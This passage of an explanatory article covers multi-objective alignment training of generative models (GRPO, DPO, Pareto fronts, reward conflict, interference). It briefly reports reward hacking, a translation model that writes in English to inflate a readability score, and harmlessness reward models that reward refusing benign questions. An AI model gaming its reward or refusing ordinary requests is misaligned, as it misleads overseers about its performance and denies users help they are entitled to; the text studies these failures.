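# Aligning Generative Models to Several Conflicting Preferences: Keeping the Objectives Separate in Training

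## What does it mean for a model's objectives to conflict?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. It first learns to imitate a very large collection of existing material, but imitation alone does not make it useful. A language model at this stage will continue an insult as readily as it answers a question. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its outputs, a stage called alignment or preference training. People judge outputs on several qualities at once, and each of these qualities is an objective. For example, they want a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, a summary to be complete and short, and a picture to look good and match its description.

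Two objectives conflict when raising one tends to lower the other. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, the most informative answer is also the most dangerous, while a refusal gives the person nothing. The common practice is to score each output on every objective, add the scores and train on the total. Other methods keep the objectives separate for longer. How much these methods can help depends partly on how strongly the objectives conflict, which researchers measure in several ways that do not always agree.

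### From preferences to training updates

Researchers treat the model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for a given prompt $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. For these models, the policy consists of those steps.

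A reward is a number that scores an output on one objective. Some rewards come from a rule, such as a word count. Others come from a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict human judgements. The training data for a reward model are usually pairs of outputs with a note of which one a person preferred, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores:

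$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding five points to every answer's score changes nothing. A helpfulness score of 3 and a harmlessness score of 3 are therefore not comparable, which causes problems when the two are added together.

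A policy that chases reward alone can drift towards strange outputs that score well without being good, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. The usual training objective guards against this with a penalty for straying from the reference model, a copy of the model from before alignment training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

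KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The best possible policy has an exact form, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write out for a weighted sum of rewards. This policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to a rival's by about 2.7; with $\beta=0.2$, by about 148. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

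Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method: the policy produces outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the better ones likelier. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each output receives an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

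$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then maximises the average of $\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)$ over the group, minus the KL penalty. Here $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip removes any further gain once $\rho_i$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction, so a single batch cannot move the policy far. The clip comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

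Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues (2023), does without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling new outputs. It takes the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it backwards for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on pairs:

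$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the loss widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected output, each measured against the reference model. Pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. The loss allows only one preferred output per pair, and the output preferred overall may well be the worse one on a particular objective.

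Papers on these methods use "differentiable" to describe different things. In work on image generators, it usually describes the reward. A scoring network computes its score from the pixels by smooth operations, so one can calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and pass that information back through the generator to its parameters. This doesn't work for ordinary text generation, because the model picks tokens from a fixed list and a token can't change slightly.

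The DPO loss is differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, wherever the preference labels come from. For example, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains summarisers to be concise by labelling the shorter of two summaries as preferred. A length comparison has no useful gradient, but the DPO loss on the resulting pairs does. The paper's method, RACO, computes such a loss and its gradient for each objective.

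GRPO and PPO need neither property from the reward. They estimate the gradient from samples, using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline that steadies the estimate. No derivative of $r$ appears on the right-hand side, so the reward can be a word count, a pass-or-fail check or a large network that the trainer treats as a sealed box. The estimate is noisy, and the cure for noise is more samples.

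### Weights and the Pareto front

A weight vector is a list of non-negative numbers $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that sum to one, where each number sets how much the corresponding objective counts. The weighted sum $w_1r_1+\dots+w_mr_m$ combines the rewards into one. Suppose four models have the following average scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at weights (0.8, 0.2) | Pareto optimal among the four |
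|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | no |
| D | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | yes |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Model B dominates C. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so they are Pareto optimal and together form the Pareto front. Equal weights select B, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 select A, and no weight vector selects C. The table also shows why a low score is poor evidence of conflict. A developer who has only model C might believe that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, even though a better-trained model would improve both. Moving from B to A does involve a trade-off, because it gains three points of helpfulness but loses four points of harmlessness.

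Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the rectangles between each model and a reference point together cover. The reference point must be worse than every model, and here it is (0, 0). Model D's rectangle covers 16 units, B's adds 24, and A's adds 6, for a total of 46. Model C's adds nothing. The hypervolume depends on the reference point, which Lee and colleagues place just below the worst score that any compared method obtained on each objective, so hypervolumes from two papers are rarely comparable. A large hypervolume also doesn't show that a model delivers the trade-off a user asked for. To measure that, Lee and colleagues also report the average weighted reward over a grid of requested weight vectors.

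Weight vectors also give the phrase "adversarial preferences" a meaning that has nothing to do with attackers. In security work, adversarial preferences belong to a person who wants the model to misbehave; Chen and colleagues mention the jailbreak studies in which people induce a model to comply with unsafe requests despite its training. In the work of Lee and colleagues the adversary is a piece of the training procedure. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one policy to follow whatever weights appear in its prompt, and maximises

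$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w_1J_1+\dots+w_mJ_m\big]$$

where $J_i$ is the policy's average reward on objective $i$ and $\text{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random weight vectors. As the policy improves, the procedure shifts $\alpha$ towards the weights that the policy currently serves worst. These are worst-case weights, and they may belong to perfectly reasonable users.

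### What the usual datasets record

The kinds of conflict a researcher can measure depend on what the annotators recorded. HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, and annotators judged each pair of answers on only one of these objectives. To find out whether the more helpful answer in a pair is also the more harmful one, a researcher has to train a reward model on each part and score the pair with both.

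BeaverTails and the related PKU-SafeRLHF, from a group at Peking University, consist of safety-relevant prompts. In the preference data, annotators compared the same two responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so each pair has both labels. Reddit TL;DR, which Stiennon and colleagues assembled in 2020, contains forum posts with two candidate summaries each and a single human judgment of overall quality, which combines coherence, accuracy and coverage. A second objective must come from another source, such as the length rule of Chen and colleagues or a network that detects unfaithful summaries.

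Image data have the same gap. Pick-a-Pic v2 holds about a million pairs of generated pictures, with one human choice per pair. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds four automatic scores to this dataset: an aesthetics score, a rating from the CLIP network of how well the picture matches its text, and two network predictions of human preference, PickScore and HPSv2.

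### Measuring conflict

The most direct test is to count how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. Lee and colleagues did this with responses to test prompts from a language model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on any reward. Two unrelated reward models would agree half the time. The last column gives the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones.

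| Dataset | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit TL;DR | summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit TL;DR | summary quality (another scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

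In dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagree on about three pairs in four. The scorers therefore conflict strongly, but the two qualities themselves may conflict less. Lee and colleagues found that policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and that the harmlessness reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, rewarded these refusals. A different harmlessness scorer penalised them.

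Separate experiments suggest the same fault. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on only the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and tested them on XSTest, which includes questions that only sound dangerous. On those questions, the models scored a proper answer above a refusal only about 6% of the time. Part of the measured conflict on HH-RLHF therefore probably comes from scorers that reward refusal rather than harmlessness. This is unlikely to explain all of the conflict, because agreement is just as low on BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful and a refusal is often right.

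If a dataset has two labels per pair, conflict can be measured without reward models by counting how often the labels disagree. Chen and colleagues did this for quality and conciseness on Reddit TL;DR and found that the better summary was the longer one in 60% of 92,858 pairs. Random labels would disagree half the time. On the table's scale, the result is 40% agreement, which is closer to chance than either of the helpfulness and harmlessness rows.

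The share of pairs on which all labels would agree by chance falls quickly as objectives are added. Jang and colleagues report that keeping only the conflict-free pairs in their image data, where each pair has five labels, means discarding 82% of the data. If the labels were independent coin tosses, ignoring ties, about 94% would be discarded. The labels therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but most pairs still contain a disagreement.

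We can measure conflict during training by comparing gradients. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the losses for two objectives. A small step of $-\eta\,g_1$ changes the second loss by about $-\eta\,g_1\cdot g_2$, so if the inner product is negative, a step that lowers the first loss raises the second. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1.

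A step can lower both losses even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. Take two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.5. A small step against their equally weighted sum lowers both losses. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the step lowers the first loss but raises the second, since $0.8\times(-0.5)+0.2=-0.2$, so the outcome depends on the weights as well as the angle. A model is Pareto critical when no direction lowers every loss. For two objectives, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto critical if the losses are smooth and the parameters are unrestricted, but a model can be Pareto critical even when a better one exists some distance away in parameter space.

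Studies of a reward model's internals also measure angles. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such studies, computes a direction for each reward term by averaging the difference between the internal activations for preferred and rejected answers. It labels two terms aligned if the cosine of their directions exceeds 0.5, orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, and the angle between two directions in a reward model does not determine the angle between two training gradients in a policy.

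Tanwar and Atanasova found causal evidence that objectives compete inside a reward model. They trained 54 small models, some on helpful pairs, some on harmless pairs and some on both. In the harmless-only models, switching off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. Nearly half of the neurons that mattered for one objective also mattered for the other.

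Their behavioural result needs careful interpretation. Of the items that at least one of the two specialists got right, the models with mixed training got only 57% right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. This standard is demanding because it counts every item that either specialist got right. On an ordinary helpfulness test, the hard AlpacaEval pairs, mixed models scored 94% and helpful-only models 96%. The large gaps are on trick questions with a wrong answer that looks good on the surface. On one such set, harmless-only models scored 74%, mixed models 21% and helpful-only models 23%.

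### Conflicting or merely unrelated

Two unrelated objectives will disagree on about half of all pairs even when there is no trade-off between them. Jang and colleagues blur the line between disagreement and trade-off when they present near-zero correlations as evidence of "reward conflict". In their image data, the aesthetic score has a correlation of 0.01 with the human choice, −0.05 with PickScore and −0.07 with CLIP. The aesthetic score therefore gives almost no information about the others, and many images could be both attractive and faithful to the prompt. The objectives still disagree within individual pairs, so a method that learns from one overall winner per pair will often learn to prefer the image with the lower aesthetic score.

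The difference has a practical effect when someone tries to trace a front. For the last pair of scorers in the agreement table, Lee and colleagues found that their single model gave nearly identical summaries whatever weights it received. Training a separate policy for each weight vector spread the results only slightly. The choice of weights has little effect for this pair because the two objectives barely conflict.

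But two objectives that are unrelated across existing outputs can still compete when training or guidance pushes hard on one of them and the generator nears the limit of what it can do. Aesthetics and CLIP are almost uncorrelated in the data of Jang and colleagues. Yet when they steered their trained generator towards aesthetics as well as towards human preference and PickScore, its aesthetic win rate against the original model rose from 81.5% to 94.8%, while its CLIP win rate fell from 57.2% to 49.1%.

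## What is lost when rewards are added into one number?

The language model Kimi k1.5, for example, was trained on a sum of rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the components as checkable rewards, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight. The total doesn't show which objective an output did well on, but in the simplest form of training, keeping the rewards separate makes no difference.

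### Why separation alone changes nothing

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the policy's average reward on objective $i$. Differentiation is linear, so

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_i w_iJ_i(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

$$\Big(\sum_i w_ir_i(x,y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\Big(r_i(x,y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

The first line concerns the true gradients, and the second concerns the estimate from a single sampled output. Suppose one trainer adds the rewards and computes one gradient, while another computes a gradient for each reward and adds them with the same weights. Both take the same step, but the second uses more computing time.

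Keeping the objectives separate matters if the trainer applies a non-linear operation to each objective before combining them, adjusts the weights in response to what happens during training, or keeps a separate model for each objective and combines the models later.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is a linear operation, and then divides by the standard deviation, which is not. For example, if two unrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, not 2. *DVAO* (2026) names the two standard ways of using GRPO with several rewards: adding the raw rewards and normalising the total, or normalising each reward and adding the resulting advantages. The first is an example of early combination and the second of late combination, and they would be identical if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation.

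The clip in GRPO and PPO is also non-linear. Suppose an output has an advantage of +2 on one objective and −1 on another, both weights are 0.5, and the output's probability has already risen by 30%, past the clip's limit of 20%. If the trainer adds the weighted advantages before clipping, the total is +0.5, and the clip removes the output from the update. If the trainer clips each objective separately, the clip removes only the +2, and the −1 still pushes the probability down. The log-sigmoid in the DPO loss has a similar effect, because the log-sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the log-sigmoids.

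### Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The last two columns give the best policy when the reference model gives each answer equal probability and the KL strength $\beta$ is 0.2.

| Answer | Rewards | Sum at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at weights (0.6, 0.4) | Probability at (0.5, 0.5) | Probability at (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38% | 58% |
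| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 38% | 21% |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23% | 21% |

Neither A nor B dominates C, so all three answers are Pareto optimal. C's weighted sum is always 0.4. The weighted sums for A and B equal the two weights, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, and no weight vector makes C the best answer. A Pareto optimal point is supported if it maximises the weighted sum for some weight vector and unsupported otherwise, so A and B are supported and C is unsupported. If C's rewards were (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted sum whenever the first weight was between 0.4 and 0.6.

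This problem largely disappears if we judge policies by their average rewards. A policy that answers A half the time and B the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives. So a policy that always answers C isn't Pareto optimal among policies, even though C is Pareto optimal among answers.

The same reasoning works in general. Take any two policies and, for each prompt, use the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second otherwise. The average rewards of this mixture are

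$$J(\pi_\alpha)=\alpha J(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi_2)$$

so they lie on the straight line between the averages of the two policies. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex. At every point on the Pareto front of a convex set, one can draw a line (or a plane, with more objectives) that has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to it gives a weight vector for which the point is optimal, so every point on this front is supported.

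This argument treats a whole answer as one choice. In a task with many steps, choosing at random between two policies at each step is not the same as choosing once at the start, and researchers had long believed that the achievable averages could have an irregular shape. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they form a convex set here too. Their proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon with one discount factor for all objectives, and policies that may act at random but follow the same rule at every step. The randomness is essential because, as *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, a policy without it can always attain the optimum for one objective, but in general not for several.

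A weight vector may still fail to select the trade-off a developer wants. With equal weights and no KL penalty, always giving A, always giving B and any mixture of the two have the same total reward. If the first weight rises to 0.51, the best policy always gives A. Lu and colleagues say this is why weighted sums do badly in practice, since almost every weight vector leads to a corner of the front and the rest leave many policies tied. The problem is milder with many prompts, because the policy switches answers at a different weight for each prompt.

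Lu and colleagues address this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. Each weight vector then has exactly one optimal trade-off, and a small change in the weights moves it only slightly. When the reference model is uniform, the KL penalty equals an entropy bonus, up to a constant, so the probabilities in the table shift gradually. But the extra term also pulls the policy away from the original objectives. In tests on a simulated one-legged robot, training became faster and steadier as they strengthened the term, but final performance fell at the highest strength they tried.

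Convexity also doesn't help a person who wants the compromise answer. Suppose A is a full answer to a risky question, B is a refusal, and C is a partial answer with a warning. A policy that chooses between A and B by coin toss has good average rewards, but a person who asks once gets either the full answer or a refusal. With equal weights, training in the example reduces the probability of C from 33% to 23%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it would fall to about 16%. To favour C, the trainer has to apply a non-linear rule to each answer before averaging. If an answer's score is the lower of its two rewards, C scores 0.4 and the others score 0. Taking the lower of the two average rewards would not work, because the coin toss would score 0.5, which is higher than C's 0.4.

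The difference between answers and averages also affects how we should interpret an experiment in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They trained policies with DPO on artificial preferences for which they knew the true front. The prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ were numbers between 0 and 1. Policies missed large parts of the front when the labels came from one reward, from a weighted sum, or only from pairs on which the two rewards agreed. Choosing the answer with the highest first reward among those that met a minimum on the second came close to the front.

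One of their two reward pairs, $r_1=(x+y)^2$ and $r_2=\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, is a continuous version of the three-answer example. Every $y$ is Pareto optimal, because a larger $y$ raises the first reward and lowers the second. Any weighted sum is highest at $y=0$ or $y=1$, so the constraint can select answers that a weighted sum cannot. However, a random policy does better than these answers on average. At $x=0$, the answer $y=0.5$ scores (0.25, −0.41), while choosing $y=1$ a quarter of the time and $y=0$ otherwise averages (0.25, −0.17).

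In the other reward pair, $r_1=e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $r_2=-\sin x-y^2$, both rewards are concave in $y$, so each efficient answer maximizes the weighted sum for some weight vector. Any gap there must come from the choice of weights or from training, not from the shape of the front.

### Large rewards and easy rewards

Even when a good trade-off is reachable, training on the sum may not find it. The weight a developer assigns is not the same as the influence a reward has. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage for a very large group of outputs:

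$$\text{Corr}(r_i,\hat A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on the advantage even though both have the same nominal weight. The standard deviations of rewards from different sources can differ this much.

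The larger variation can be pure noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards that ranked the actions identically on average. The only obstacle was random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third (the second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it). GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though the objectives did not conflict.

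They then trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and the output scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. A Japanese model called Sarashina also lost accuracy, but the judge preferred its trained version in 66% of comparisons.

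Correlation between rewards also affects the size of the update. *CorrGRPO* (2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a total includes the covariances between its parts. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.65, their total has a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 1.41 if they are uncorrelated. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it magnifies the differences that remain after two conflicting rewards mostly cancel. Covariances also grow with the scale of the rewards, so correlations among small-scale rewards have little effect on this scaling.

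Putting all rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem, because a reward's variation changes as the model learns. A pass-or-fail reward with pass probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 when half the outputs pass but only 0.22 when 5% or 95% pass. An objective that the model meets half the time therefore has more than twice the influence of one it meets 5% of the time, and tends to improve first. Even when 95% of outputs meet an objective, it has as much influence as one with a 5% pass rate, which has far more room to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, identify this continued influence as a flaw of fixed weights, along with GRPO's tendency to merge different reward combinations that have the same total.

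The easy reward is not always obvious beforehand. *SAW* (2026) used GRPO with equal weights to train a model to use software tools. The reward for correctness levelled off quickly while the reward for format was still changing, although one might expect a model to learn the format of an answer before its content.

### Cross-objective interference

Sometimes one objective gets worse while the others improve. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered during training, the fall exceeds a measure of random fluctuation, and at least one other objective improves after the peak. They chose 15% because it separated their own runs. Training on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while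 the multi-objective runs they compared it with lost 23% to 45%.

Their explanation begins with one small training step. Let $p$ be the current policy and $s$ the combined score. The step finds the policy that maximises the average of $s$ minus $\frac{1}{\eta}$ times the KL divergence from $p$, where $\eta$ is the step size. As in the general solution for a KL penalty, the new policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales. For small $\eta$,

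$$p^+(y\mid x)\approx p(y\mid x)\big[1+\eta\,(s(x,y)-\bar s(x))\big]$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ and summing over outputs gives the change in objective $m$:

$$\Delta J_m\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r_m,s)\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[w_m\text{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}w_j\text{Cov}(r_m,r_j)\Big]$$

An objective improves if outputs with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. Its own variance always helps it, but a large negative covariance with a heavily weighted reward can outweigh this benefit. The covariances depend on the outputs the policy currently produces, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later under the same weights.

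The range of weights that improves both objectives can be narrow. In the three-answer example, each reward has a variance of 0.169 under the uniform policy, and their covariance is −0.164. Both objectives therefore improve only if the first weight is between about 0.493 and 0.507. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second reward has a covariance of −0.031 with the total, so the second objective declines from the first step.

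The derivation assumes that training follows the score without clipping. Lu and Jiang also show that clipping in GRPO and PPO preserves a predicted improvement if it removes a small enough part of the update.

The experiments compared equal fixed weights, called Linear, with eight methods that adapt the weights or combine the gradients differently, and with COVER, the paper's own remedy. The main test used mathematics problems and three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the correct final answer, and clarity required a visible answer and step-by-step structure. Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all responses so far in that training run, a standard that becomes stricter as responses shorten.

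Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, which covered ten methods on three small models. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only Linear produced interference. A repeat of the test with GRPO produced interference in 21 of 30 runs, again almost all on the Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one reward at a time to check whether the objectives were interfering with each other. Length is in tokens.

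| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall in accuracy from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three (Linear) | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

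Most of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from training on the rewards together, not from general instability. But it isn't clear that the weighted sum has failed. The three final scores add up to 2.32 under Linear and 2.03 after training on accuracy alone. With equal weights, a gain in conciseness counts as much as an equal gain in accuracy, and Linear gained more in conciseness than it lost in accuracy. The totals are only roughly comparable, since conciseness is measured against each run's own average length. Still, the definition of interference doesn't distinguish a training failure from a trade-off that the weights imply. The accuracy of 0.359 is also far above the starting value of 0.020.

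Other results are harder to defend as sensible trade-offs. On programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In summarisation, the score for covering the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Larger models were also affected. Ministral-8B's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 0.74 to 0.51, well below its starting value.

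The covariance explains some of these declines but not the main one. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness (measured by a capped word count) had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. On the mathematics problems, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet it fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Summary coverage also collapsed with few negative covariances. On safety data, by contrast, helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance was slightly negative.

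Lu and Jiang attribute the unexplained declines to the law covering only a single small step. Another likely reason is that the derivation lets each output's probability change independently, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. The declines weren't foreseeable from the angles between the objectives' gradients either, since the cosines were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero during training.

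COVER uses the covariance to adjust the weights. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantage that the update actually applies, and compares it with a target $c_m^*$:

$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\exp\big(\eta_w\max(0,\,c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big)$$

The constant $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weight rises. If every covariance is above its target, the weights stay the same. On the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Targets within the normal range of the covariance had no clear benefit. The higher targets were unreachable, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until, with the highest target, it made up 74% of the total. In that setting, COVER works more like a schedule that steadily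 moves weight to accuracy than like a controller.

The timing of weight changes may still matter. In the instruction-following test, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave a score of 0.676 for following constraints, against 0.714 with COVER, but the fixed weights did better on helpfulness. COVER also slowed the decline on programming tasks, but it did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage, because the weight rose too slowly. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective but reduces conciseness, and does not improve the overall trade-off.

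Lu and Jiang use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition to explain why adding rewards together harms some models and not others. The condition requires the gradient of the combined score to stay large while the policy is far from the optimum. If it fails, training can stall at a solution that favours the easy objectives. They derive a lower bound on the condition's constant, and this bound grows with the probability that the policy gives to the single best response. Even with every other term at its most favourable value, the bound is positive for a 100-token response only if the policy already gives that exact wording a probability above about 17%. Lu and Jiang could not compute all the terms for modern language models, and a training method based on an approximation did not help.

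Response length may be a simpler explanation. In tests of larger models, responses from four models shrank to about 100 tokens, and accuracy fell on all four, though only slightly on one. Qwen3-8B kept its responses at about 650 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80. The small Qwen3 model fits this pattern, since its accuracy fell under Linear as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens. Models that need to write out steps to solve a problem may lose accuracy when the conciseness reward removes those steps.

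## Does normalising each reward separately help?

When GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, the rewards that vary most can dominate the others. One remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) do this in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which keeps GRPO's sampling and clipping and changes only how the advantages are calculated.

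### How GDPO calculates an advantage

Let $r_k^{(i,j)}$ be the reward on objective $k$ for output $j$ of the $G$ outputs for prompt $i$. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, as GRPO does with the total:

$$A_k^{(i,j)}=\frac{r_k^{(i,j)}-\text{mean}\big(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}{\text{std}\big(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}$$

It then adds the results with the developer's weights, $A^{(i,j)}=\sum_k w_kA_k^{(i,j)}$. Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts:

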